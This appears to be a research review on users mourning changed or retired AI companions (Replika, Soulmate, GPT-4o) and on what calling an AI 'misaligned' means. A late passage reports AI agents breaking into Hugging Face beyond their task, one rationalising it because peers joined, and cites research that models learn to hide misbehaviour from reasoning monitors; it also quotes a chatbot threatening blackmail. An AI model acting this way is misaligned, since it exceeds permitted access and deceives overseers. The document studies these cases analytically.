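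To find out whether losing a companion differs from losing any other product, the researchers first asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they used had ceased to exist. On scales up to 100, the users expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47), app, car, voice assistant or game character, but less than a pet (75). They expected to be no more disappointed and frustrated at losing Replika than at losing their favourite app (both 75), so they evidently distinguished mourning from disappointment. These users were probably devoted to the product, since Replika's chief executive had helped to post the survey on its official channels.

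De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of a change directly in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Participants imagined that the company had updated their app. Half read that their companion thought and acted as before, and half read that it was cold towards them and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Some in each group also read that they could return to the original version. Participants then answered six questions, two each on whether they had lost the original companion, how much they would mourn it, and how much value the app had lost for them.

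| Mean mourning (scale up to 100) | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

An option to go back to the earlier version, like the one Luka offered in March 2023, reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold, but participants still mourned it more than an unchanged one. Even with that option, they rated identity discontinuity at 70 when the companion had turned cold and 23 when it had not. When nothing had changed, the option slightly increased mourning, and the researchers suggest that it made people suspect a hidden change.

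In a mediation analysis, identity discontinuity accounted for nearly all of the effect of coldness on mourning. It also linked coldness to devaluation, the loss of the app's value. These results are weaker than they look because participants answered all six questions on the same page, and saying that they would mourn the original companion more or less implies that it is gone. The researchers had also planned a different model, in which the option to go back would reduce mourning after people had noticed a loss of identity. They changed it when the data suggested that the option made people less likely to see such a loss at all.

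Another experiment, with 302 users, gives some reason to doubt that lost identity is the whole explanation. This time the updates made the companion more capable:

| Update | Identity discontinuity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Understands language much better | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| Talks to over 8,000 other users at once and loves over 600 of them | 57.2 | 40.0 |

Better language skills raised identity discontinuity by 27 points but participants' mourning by only 8. Compared with that companion, the one with 600 other lovers scored only 12 points higher on identity discontinuity, but participants mourned 19 points more. Damage to the relationship seems to matter as well, because if mourning depended only on loss of identity, the better language skills should have caused the larger increase in mourning.

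A companion who loves 600 other people is unfaithful by ordinary standards, and infidelity was the betrayal people most often recalled in Lalot's earlier research. Participants might have said this companion had betrayed them, but the experiment's three measures didn't include betrayal.

### When the app closes

When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users lost their companions altogether, rather than being left with a changed version as they would be after an update. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Jaime Banks's study of these users, *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). They variously described the end of the relationship as a deletion, a departure or a death, and how they coped depended on what they thought a companion was. Some thought theirs could be moved, and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others thought it existed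 only in the app, and grieved for it as they would for someone who had died.

Users who see the companion as a character that can exist elsewhere would complain that the company closed the place where they used to meet, while those who think it could exist only in the app would complain that the company ended its life.

Recreating a companion on another app doesn't always work. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 Reddit posts about Replika and 4,401 comments on them. One user had copied a companion to four other apps, and none of the copies met expectations. After Luka restricted erotic role play, some users recreated their Replikas on other services, including Soulmate, and some of them described this as "cheating on" their Replika. These users felt that they and the chatbot could each be unfaithful to the other.

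Replika updates caused distress so often that users had a name for it, "post update blues". They also called themselves "test bunnies" for Luka, Replika's developer. Henriksen and colleagues liken the harm users reported to the feeling of being betrayed or abandoned by a real companion. Their study was about privacy and safety, and they did not count how many users felt this way.

### The protest over GPT-4o

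OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a companion, but many people use it as one. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems featured in 36.7% of them and Replika in 1.6%, although Replika users have forums of their own. Posts about coping with model updates and loss made up 16.7% of the sample.

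Many of these users were attached to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had picked a specific one. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

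The earliest study, Naito's *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), collected 150 posts about GPT-4o from the first 48 hours, over 90% of them from X. It found expressions of emotional attachment in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes the difference to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships. But the search may have found different kinds of people in each language, and the study has no information about who they were. Naito also assigned each post to only one category and put ambiguous posts in the more emotional one, which probably raised both percentages.

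Lai studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. None of the ten codes fitted 59% of the posts. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them, so a few dedicated protesters strongly influenced these figures.

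Lai also searched the posts for particular words. Of the 31 posts that used coercive language about the change, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Words of grief, attachment and betrayal were about equally common in both groups. Lai concludes that losing the choice of model, rather than losing a companion, turned private complaints into a protest about rights. This is plausible, but 31 posts is a very small sample, and the two word lists seem to overlap. Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive language and "consent" as an example of rights language, so one phrase could put a post in both categories.

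The largest study is Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, which covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting was heaviest around the retirement in February, even though OpenAI had given notice this time. Wu had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to code. Some 22,879 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o:

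| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

A post could give two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. To check the coding of reasons, Wu had five language models and one person code the same 200 posts, and they agreed moderately well. Wu has not yet checked the coding of users' demands this way, so the figures for demands below are less certain.

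### Whom users accuse

A user who feels betrayed after an update may be accusing the chatbot, the company, or the company for what it did to the chatbot. Researchers have recorded complaints of all three kinds:

| Who is accused | What users said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | "My AI husband rejected me for the first time" | Pataranutaporn and colleagues |
| The chatbot | "inconsistent and sometimes hurtful interactions of my Replika" | Henriksen and colleagues |
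| The company | "That's a basic right that you took away." | Lai |
| The company | "you solely focus on the safety of your business" | Henriksen and colleagues |
| The company, for what it did to the chatbot | "It feels like they basically lobotomized my Replika" | Tong |
| The company, for what it did to the chatbot | "she has also been subjected to exploitation and mistreatment" | Henriksen and colleagues |

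(Henriksen and colleagues reworded their quotations to protect users' privacy, so these give the meaning but not the exact words.)

None of the six quotations contains the word "betrayed". Rejection, violated rights and mistreatment can be part of a betrayal but can also happen without one.

A user who says her AI husband rejected her treats the change as his decision. In the last two quotations, the chatbot is instead a victim. A man who becomes cold after a lobotomy hasn't betrayed his wife, because someone else has damaged him. Butterworth thought Lily Rose was aware of her own decline, and said that what broke his heart was "that she knows it". A user who sees the chatbot as a victim may feel that the company has betrayed her by harming someone she loves. The company has also betrayed the chatbot only if the chatbot had trusted it.

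Whether a user can sensibly accuse the chatbot or only the company depends partly on whether the companion is still the same one. If the cold Lily Rose is the one Butterworth married, he can hold her coldness against her, but if the original is gone, the cold one is a different companion who never promised him anything, and he can only accuse the company. People who think the companion lost more of its identity should therefore accuse the chatbot less and the company more. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments could test this by adding two questions.

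Some complaints can be read in more than one way. The user who wrote about hurtful interactions with a Replika also accused Luka of failing to foresee the problem. Another user wrote "This feels cruel, Sam" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and could have meant cruel to users or to GPT-4o.

Users of GPT-4o seem to have directed most of their anger at the company. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 39% went to Altman and another 10% to OpenAI, although some replies may have been pleas or thanks, and nobody could reply to GPT-4o itself. Wu's study found 27,560 posts that made a specific demand. In 46% of them, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, in 42% they asked to keep GPT-4o or have it back, and in only 1% they asked for compensation or a similar remedy. These findings fit Carro and Lagnado's bank robbery experiment, in which a careless developer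 got more blame than the AI.

It is harder to tell how many people saw GPT-4o as a victim. Wu's rights and welfare category applied to 12% of the posts with demands, but it covers the rights of users as well as those of AI. The forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, so its members may say less there about harm to their companions than they would in private.

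None of these studies shows how many users felt betrayed. Lai's word search put grief, betrayal and attachment into a single category, which about 14% of posts matched. The words "goodbye", "friend" and "soul" counted as much as "betrayal". Naito's main category was attachment, and Wu's largest category of reasons combines trust with emotional support and loss. The model that De Freitas and colleagues used could detect anger and sadness but had no label for betrayal. These feelings often occur together, but people can grieve without feeling betrayed, or be angry about a lost feature without grieving. Users writing for an audience may also exaggerate, as Lai points out, especially when they hope to change a company's mind.

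### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many GPT-4o users said the newer models were cold and had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by having GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, respond to the same 14 scripted conversations. In one, a lonely retired person talks to the AI every day, and in another, a 17-year-old describes self-harm. Each model went through every conversation five times, and another AI system scored each of the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

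| Mean score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not significant (p = 0.115). The scores in Keeman and Keeman's study varied little, so empathy is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 0.15 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice. Early in the conversation about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

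These scores don't show that users were wrong. No human rated the replies, and the AI judge ran on a platform owned by the first author's company. All three models had instructions to be warm, which may have hidden differences in how the models behave without those instructions. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, but the model that first replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT was GPT-5.

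The scripted conversations also had no shared past, which was much of what users said they had lost. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." If someone replaced a woman's friend with a stranger who scored just as high for empathy, she would still have lost her friend, and she would still have a complaint against whoever replaced him.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that people miss GPT-4o because it was less consistent. It sometimes failed badly but had moments of unusual insight, and people remember the best moments of an experience more than the average. The researchers didn't test this on users, and their empathy scores give it little support. GPT-4o's scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63), and o4-mini's varied more than either (0.81), although it inspired no comparable protest. The researchers say o4-mini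 was mainly a model for developers, so few people had the chance to grow fond of it.

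## What ordinary usage shows about calling an AI aligned or misaligned

Developers and researchers now routinely describe AI systems as misaligned. A sceptic may object that only something with aims can have the wrong ones, and that nobody has shown that a chatbot has any. One possible reply, the argument from usage, starts from the way people ordinarily talk about machines:

1. People apply agent-only words to machines, such as "lied" and "betrayed", and mean them literally. (An agent-only word is one usually thought literally true only of something with aims or attitudes.)
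2. The way competent speakers use such words fixes what the words mean.
3. "Misaligned" works like these words.
4. A machine can therefore be literally misaligned, and nobody has to prove first that it is an agent in some richer sense.

All three premises of this argument have problems, though its conclusion may still be true for a different reason. If the argument worked, surveys could settle a dispute that philosophers have not settled.

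### Whether people who change their answers mean them

Kneer found that most participants said a robot had lied even when its statement happened to be true. This is the best evidence that people mean such words when they apply them to robots. The evidence for "betrayed" is weaker, because researchers haven't cleanly separated it from "disappointed".

People's answers also change easily. After watching a video of under five minutes, people attributed greater mental capacities to chatbots. Malle and Scheutz found their usual pattern of blame for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. In Nguyen and colleagues' mock trials, most jurors never blamed the AI when they could also blame the user and the deployer.

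Not all of these changes suggest that people are speaking loosely. In Carro and Lagnado's bank robbery story, Henry also got less blame when more parties were involved, and nobody would conclude that people had blamed Henry only figuratively. People may treat a robot's body as evidence of what the robot can do. The effect of the video is more worrying, because it suggests that many people have no settled view.

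Most of the evidence also comes from stories. Stuart and Kneer discuss Schmetkamp's suggestion that we understand artificial agents as we understand fictional characters, who can represent beliefs and emotions without having them. They think their results count against it because participants didn't switch to a more cautious wording than "knew". But the study's design gave participants little reason to switch. It is plausible that people mean "knew" and "lied" when they read about an imaginary robot, but much less certain that they mean such words about a chatbot they use themselves.

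### What usage can settle

Usage may settle that lying requires an intention to deceive, but not whether any chatbot has one. Speakers of English likewise decide what "poisonous" means, but they can't make a mushroom poisonous by calling it that. If "lied" applies only to agents, people who apply it literally to a chatbot are claiming that the chatbot has aims or attitudes, and they could all be wrong. The argument from usage therefore also needs the premise that people are right about the machine.

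A defender could reply that general opinion alone decides whether some words apply. A hat that everybody thinks is unfashionable can't be fashionable. Stuart and Kneer say something similar about blame, which they call a social phenomenon, and they add that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. But public opinion isn't enough to make someone guilty, because the public sometimes blames an innocent person and later admits its mistake.

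If speakers share a bias, their usage can mislead us even about what a word means. Philosophers disagree about whether people share such a bias in the chairman experiment. Knobe thinks that people who call only the harm intentional are using the word competently. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues report that McCann also thinks people are not making a mistake, while Alicke and Nadelhoffer think they are. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also describe Adams and Steadman's proposal that people have further beliefs about the chairman's attitudes. If so, people's answers could be correct even if "intentionally" has no moral content.

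This dispute affects what we should say about machines. Suppose an AI system running a company knowingly pollutes a river for profit. If Knobe is right, it may have polluted the river intentionally in the ordinary sense, even if it had no interest in harming the river. If Nadelhoffer is right, people who say so are expressing a wish to blame, and a bigger survey would only measure their bias more precisely.

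A large majority doesn't show that people are competent. Many people expect a coin that has landed heads five times to land tails next, but this is a mistake about coins, not part of the meaning of "chance". Researchers would learn more by showing each participant both chairman stories and asking her to justify any difference between her answers. If she says a decent chairman would have stopped the harmful program, she has a reason. If she can't think of a reason and takes her answer back, she was probably making a mistake. Some people would take back a good answer just to seem consistent, so participants' reasons matter more than how many change their minds.

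Stuart and Kneer accept that people may be wrong to blame machines, but give three reasons to study these judgements anyway. If enough people make the same mistake, it will eventually have moral and legal significance. Engineers need to know how people will react to their machines, justified or not. Researchers can also compare AI systems with corporations, which people blame although a corporation doesn't obviously have all the mental traits that blame requires. These are good reasons to run the experiments, but they would hold even if people were wrong, so they don't support the argument from usage.

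### Closer to "unfit" than to "disloyal"

In everyday English, "misaligned" doesn't seem to apply only to agents. People call wheels, teeth and columns of text misaligned and mean it literally, though none of these has aims.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is also a relation between two things. We have to know what should agree with what. When Lily Rose turned down Travis Butterworth, the Replika chatbot was aligned with its developer, Luka, but not with Butterworth.

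Jha and colleagues find three main ideas of alignment in AI research:

| Idea | When an AI system is misaligned |
|---|---|
| Task reliability | It performs worse in some respect than the most competent system would |
| Social judiciousness | It creates, continues or worsens harmful trends in society |
| Takeover avoidance | It optimises for undesirable effects in the world |

Only takeover avoidance sounds much like a demand for loyalty. Researchers working on that problem first used the phrase "AI alignment" around 2016, and other researchers adopted it later. But Jha and colleagues think task reliability is closer to how people use "alignment" outside the field.

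Different senses of "aligned" can conflict. If engineers train a chatbot to invent fewer facts, it becomes more aligned in the sense that it does its tasks more reliably. Researchers worried about an AI takeover may object that this makes the chatbot more capable without making its goals any safer.

Much of the research on today's systems uses "misaligned" to mean something like "unfit for purpose". *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) applies the word to any system whose traits differ from those workers would have preferred. By this definition, misaligned AI caused 179 of the 214 workplace incidents in the study. The most common mismatch was a basic system where the worker needed a precise one, which is a fault but hardly disloyalty. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) says that alignment concerns whether a robot should do something,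 not whether it could. One of its examples is a robot that crushes a bag of chips by picking it up too forcefully, which a robot could do without wanting anything.

A thing can have a purpose without having aims of its own. A knife is for cutting, and a blunt one is bad at it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) uses Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts to describe AI systems as purposive without treating them as humanlike agents. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) note in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that when an older, rule-based AI system did something its developer hadn't intended, people said it had a bug. Calling such behaviour "misalignment" instead is fairly recent, and it doesn't give the software aims.

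AI experts don't agree on a meaning of "aligned" that other people could borrow. This is a problem for a defender of the argument from usage, who might say that experts are the competent speakers of a technical term. A driver who says her car needs a new catalytic converter means whatever mechanics mean by it, even if she has no idea what the part does. Many AI experts, however, don't know the subject of alignment well. In a survey of 111 of them, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 33% had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had only heard of it, while 47% knew it well or fairly well.

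If "misaligned" means "unfit for purpose", a machine can be literally misaligned without being an agent. The argument from usage then has a true conclusion, but we don't need experiments about lying robots to establish it. Calling a system misaligned in this sense also implies nothing about its motives. Christiano defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what someone wants, so anyone who calls a system aligned in his sense has to show that it tries to do things. People shouldn't defend the word using the weaker meaning and then draw conclusions about what the system wants.

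### Whether people are really talking about the makers

An opposite argument, also based on usage, is that people who blame a machine are really criticising whoever built it, just as someone who curses a badly drafted law is criticising the legislators. "Misaligned" would then be a criticism of the developers, whether or not the machine had aims.

Some people do seem to think this way. Some of Komatsu and colleagues' participants blamed the robot's designers, and many of those who protested about GPT-4o addressed OpenAI or its chief executive.

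Stuart and Kneer's idea that people look past a harmful robot for a responsible human doesn't support this argument, because people would have no need to look past the robot if blaming it were already a way of blaming its makers. Stuart and Kneer add that people may want to make an example of somebody, which is pointless with a robot because publicly unplugging it wouldn't deter other robots.

Other results also count against the idea that the AI stands in for its developer. Participants blamed Jarvis much more when he knew about the pollution, although the story didn't mention what his makers knew. Adding a careless developer to Carro and Lagnado's bank robbery scenario didn't significantly change how much participants blamed the AI. If the AI had been standing in for the developer, that blame should have fallen sharply.

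Developers also don't intend everything their systems do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", and calls it misaligned because nobody intended such outputs. Its developers may have been careless, but they weren't threatening anyone. Conversely, a company could deserve severe criticism for a system that is aligned with it, such as a chatbot that flatters lonely users into buying upgrades, as its designers planned. A verdict on a system can therefore differ from a verdict on its makers, even if some people express both in the same words.

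### Reading motives off outcomes

A judgment about a system's motives should help us predict what the system will do next, but it can't if we inferred bad motives only from a bad outcome.

Suppose two AI systems each run a company. Both aim only at profit and are indifferent to the environment, but one chooses a program that harms it and the other chooses one that helps it. If people judged these systems as the German sample judged the chairman, 90.5% would say that the first system affected the environment intentionally, but only 7.5% would say this of the second. An engineer who took these judgments as evidence about motives would conclude that the systems had different aims, although they would behave identically if they swapped companies. The difference may be smaller for machines, since Kegel and Ghanem found the side-effect effect for an android but not for a humanoid robot.

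Bad outcomes may also affect how much people think a machine knows. In the fertilizer experiment, participants who had read that the robot knew about the pollution rated its knowledge lower when people fell ill than when nobody did. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053) and may be due to chance. If it is real, bad outcomes can also make people judge a machine's state of mind too leniently.

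Users have the same difficulty with real systems, because they see only what a system does. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, developed a 13-item questionnaire on how far a system seems to share its user's values. In one test, an AI travel agent planned a budget trip to London. One version chose London, England, while the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The second version scored much lower overall (d = 0.83) and also lower on the items about understanding (d = 0.45), such as "can put itself in my shoes". Confusing two cities is weak evidence of a lack of empathy, although ignoring the budget is somewhat better evidence.

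Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only *perceived* alignment. They warn that if developers trained a system to raise its score, it might learn only to appear to understand its users.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that if we treat harm as evidence of misalignment, "misaligned" becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called the system aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, people judging by consequences would have to call the system misaligned, although it had not changed. In negligence cases, courts avoid this mistake by considering what a person could have known when she acted. The paper recommends that we likewise decide in advance which intentions or other targets a system should meet.

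According to the same paper, both OpenAI and METR, an organisation that investigates the behaviour of AI agents, now count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not it does harm. These definitions stop the verdict from depending on luck, but they still concern behaviour, and METR treats motives as a further question. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, METR called for investigations into the "motives" behind the most serious incidents, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

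One agent involved in the break-in had written that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack. This statement is better evidence about the agent's motives than the break-in, because an agent that had misunderstood its instructions would not have written it. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also cites research showing that systems can learn to hide misbehaviour when developers train them against monitors that read their reasoning.

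Good behaviour can mislead us as well. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* notes that a robot may do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. We can learn more by changing the choices a system has. Engineers could offer the profit-seeking system that caused pollution a second program that earns just as much without harming the environment. If it chose the clean program every time, it would evidently avoid harm when doing so didn't reduce its profit. If it chose at random, it would seem indifferent to harm, and if it kept choosing the harmful program, harm might be among its aims. This evidence still comes from behaviour, but not from the behaviour that prompted the accusation, so the accusation could turn out to be false.

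### Giving the word a new meaning on purpose

Researchers can use a word in a new sense if they define it. In physics, a person who holds a heavy box motionless does no work on it, and a survey showing that most people would call this work wouldn't refute that.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, redefines the alignment problem using a model from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee. LaCroix says that an AI system has no inherent values, only an objective that people programmed. An alignment problem can arise whenever this objective differs from what people really want, or when the people and the system have different information. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system has motives. It draws attention to who sets the objective and who can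 challenge it, and LaCroix also asks which people count as principals. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected have the least power to correct the system.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, also use the word without assuming that today's systems are agents. They distinguish a machine that acts in line with our values from one that shares them, which would require a genuinely moral agent. Because they think full alignment is impossible, they ask which misalignment we can accept. Their comparison is with a playground, where nobody can prevent every fall, but designers can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. They would accept misalignment if the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified and people can revise their assessment of it. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether "misaligned" matches ordinary usage.

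A new definition can still mislead people who don't know it. LaCroix and two colleagues argue that "alignment" suggests moral harmony to the public, while engineers often measure something much narrower, such as how well a system matches people's recorded preferences. A company can benefit from the moral meaning, then fall back on the technical one when challenged. They call this "glosslighting", and think it can happen without any intent to deceive. They don't object to all technical terms, and accept that "agent" has a legitimate technical use. A company could avoid the problem by saying whom its system is aligned with, and whether it means the system's behaviour or its motives.

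### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could test whether the public hears "aligned" as a moral term, but no study seems to have asked people without special training to apply "aligned" or "misaligned" as they see fit. Hegemann and colleagues' questionnaire contains neither word. In He, Shorrer and Xia's *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted an AI's economic choices and expected them to be more like human choices than they were. The researchers call this overestimating alignment, but the participants didn't have to use the word.

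In two other studies, participants did use the word, but not spontaneously. For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues had 12 researchers keep "misalignment diaries" about their use of chatbots. Participants recorded invented sources, useless code fixes, and mostly American material in reply to a broad question about movements against slavery. These are mainly failures to do a job well, which suggests the meaning "unfit for purpose". But the instructions had defined misalignment as any moment when a response "didn't quite fit the situation", so the entries partly reflect that definition. For *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five computer science students ranked replies by what "an aligned assistant" should say, but the researchers had selected people likely to already have views on alignment.

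A better experiment could use a story about an assistant that a customer asks for the cheapest flight. Four versions would separate what the assistant is trying to do from how well the customer does:

| What happens | If "misaligned" is like "disloyal" | If "misaligned" is like "unfit for purpose" |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant looks for the cheapest flight and finds it | Not misaligned | Not misaligned |
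| It looks for the cheapest flight but misreads a price, and the customer overpays | Not misaligned | Misaligned |
| It looks for the flight that pays it the highest commission, and the customer overpays | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| It looks for the highest commission, but that flight happens to be the cheapest | Misaligned | Not misaligned |

The misread price and the lucky commission are the most informative versions, because the two meanings of "misaligned" lead to opposite answers in each. If 50% of people called the assistant misaligned in one version and 70% did in the other, researchers would need about 93 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Other participants should read the same four stories with a human travel agent in place of the assistant.

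The researchers shouldn't define "misaligned" for participants. They could first ask participants to describe the assistant in their own words, then have them choose the best description from a list that includes "misaligned", "disloyal", "faulty" and "badly made". They should also ask participants whether they had heard of AI alignment before, and give the same stories to AI researchers for comparison. The assistant should sound the same in every version of the stories. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), 20 people judged an AI that tried to speak for them as much by its style and the reasons it gave as by what it said.

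To test whether people are judging the makers, half of those who read about the commission could learn that the company had told the AI to seek it, and the other half that the AI had picked up this goal in training without the company's knowledge. All of them would rate the company separately. If people use "misaligned" to judge the makers' intentions, fewer should choose it when the company did not know about the goal.

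The researchers could also vary whether participants know how the assistant decides. In *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026), 150 people read about AI systems that reasoned like humans, reasoned like machines or hid their reasoning, and said which they preferred for various tasks. In the flight experiment, some participants could read only which flight the assistant chose and whether it was the cheapest, so they would have to guess what it was trying to do. If they accused it of seeking a commission much more often when the customer overpaid, the difference would measure how far they inferred its motives from the outcome.
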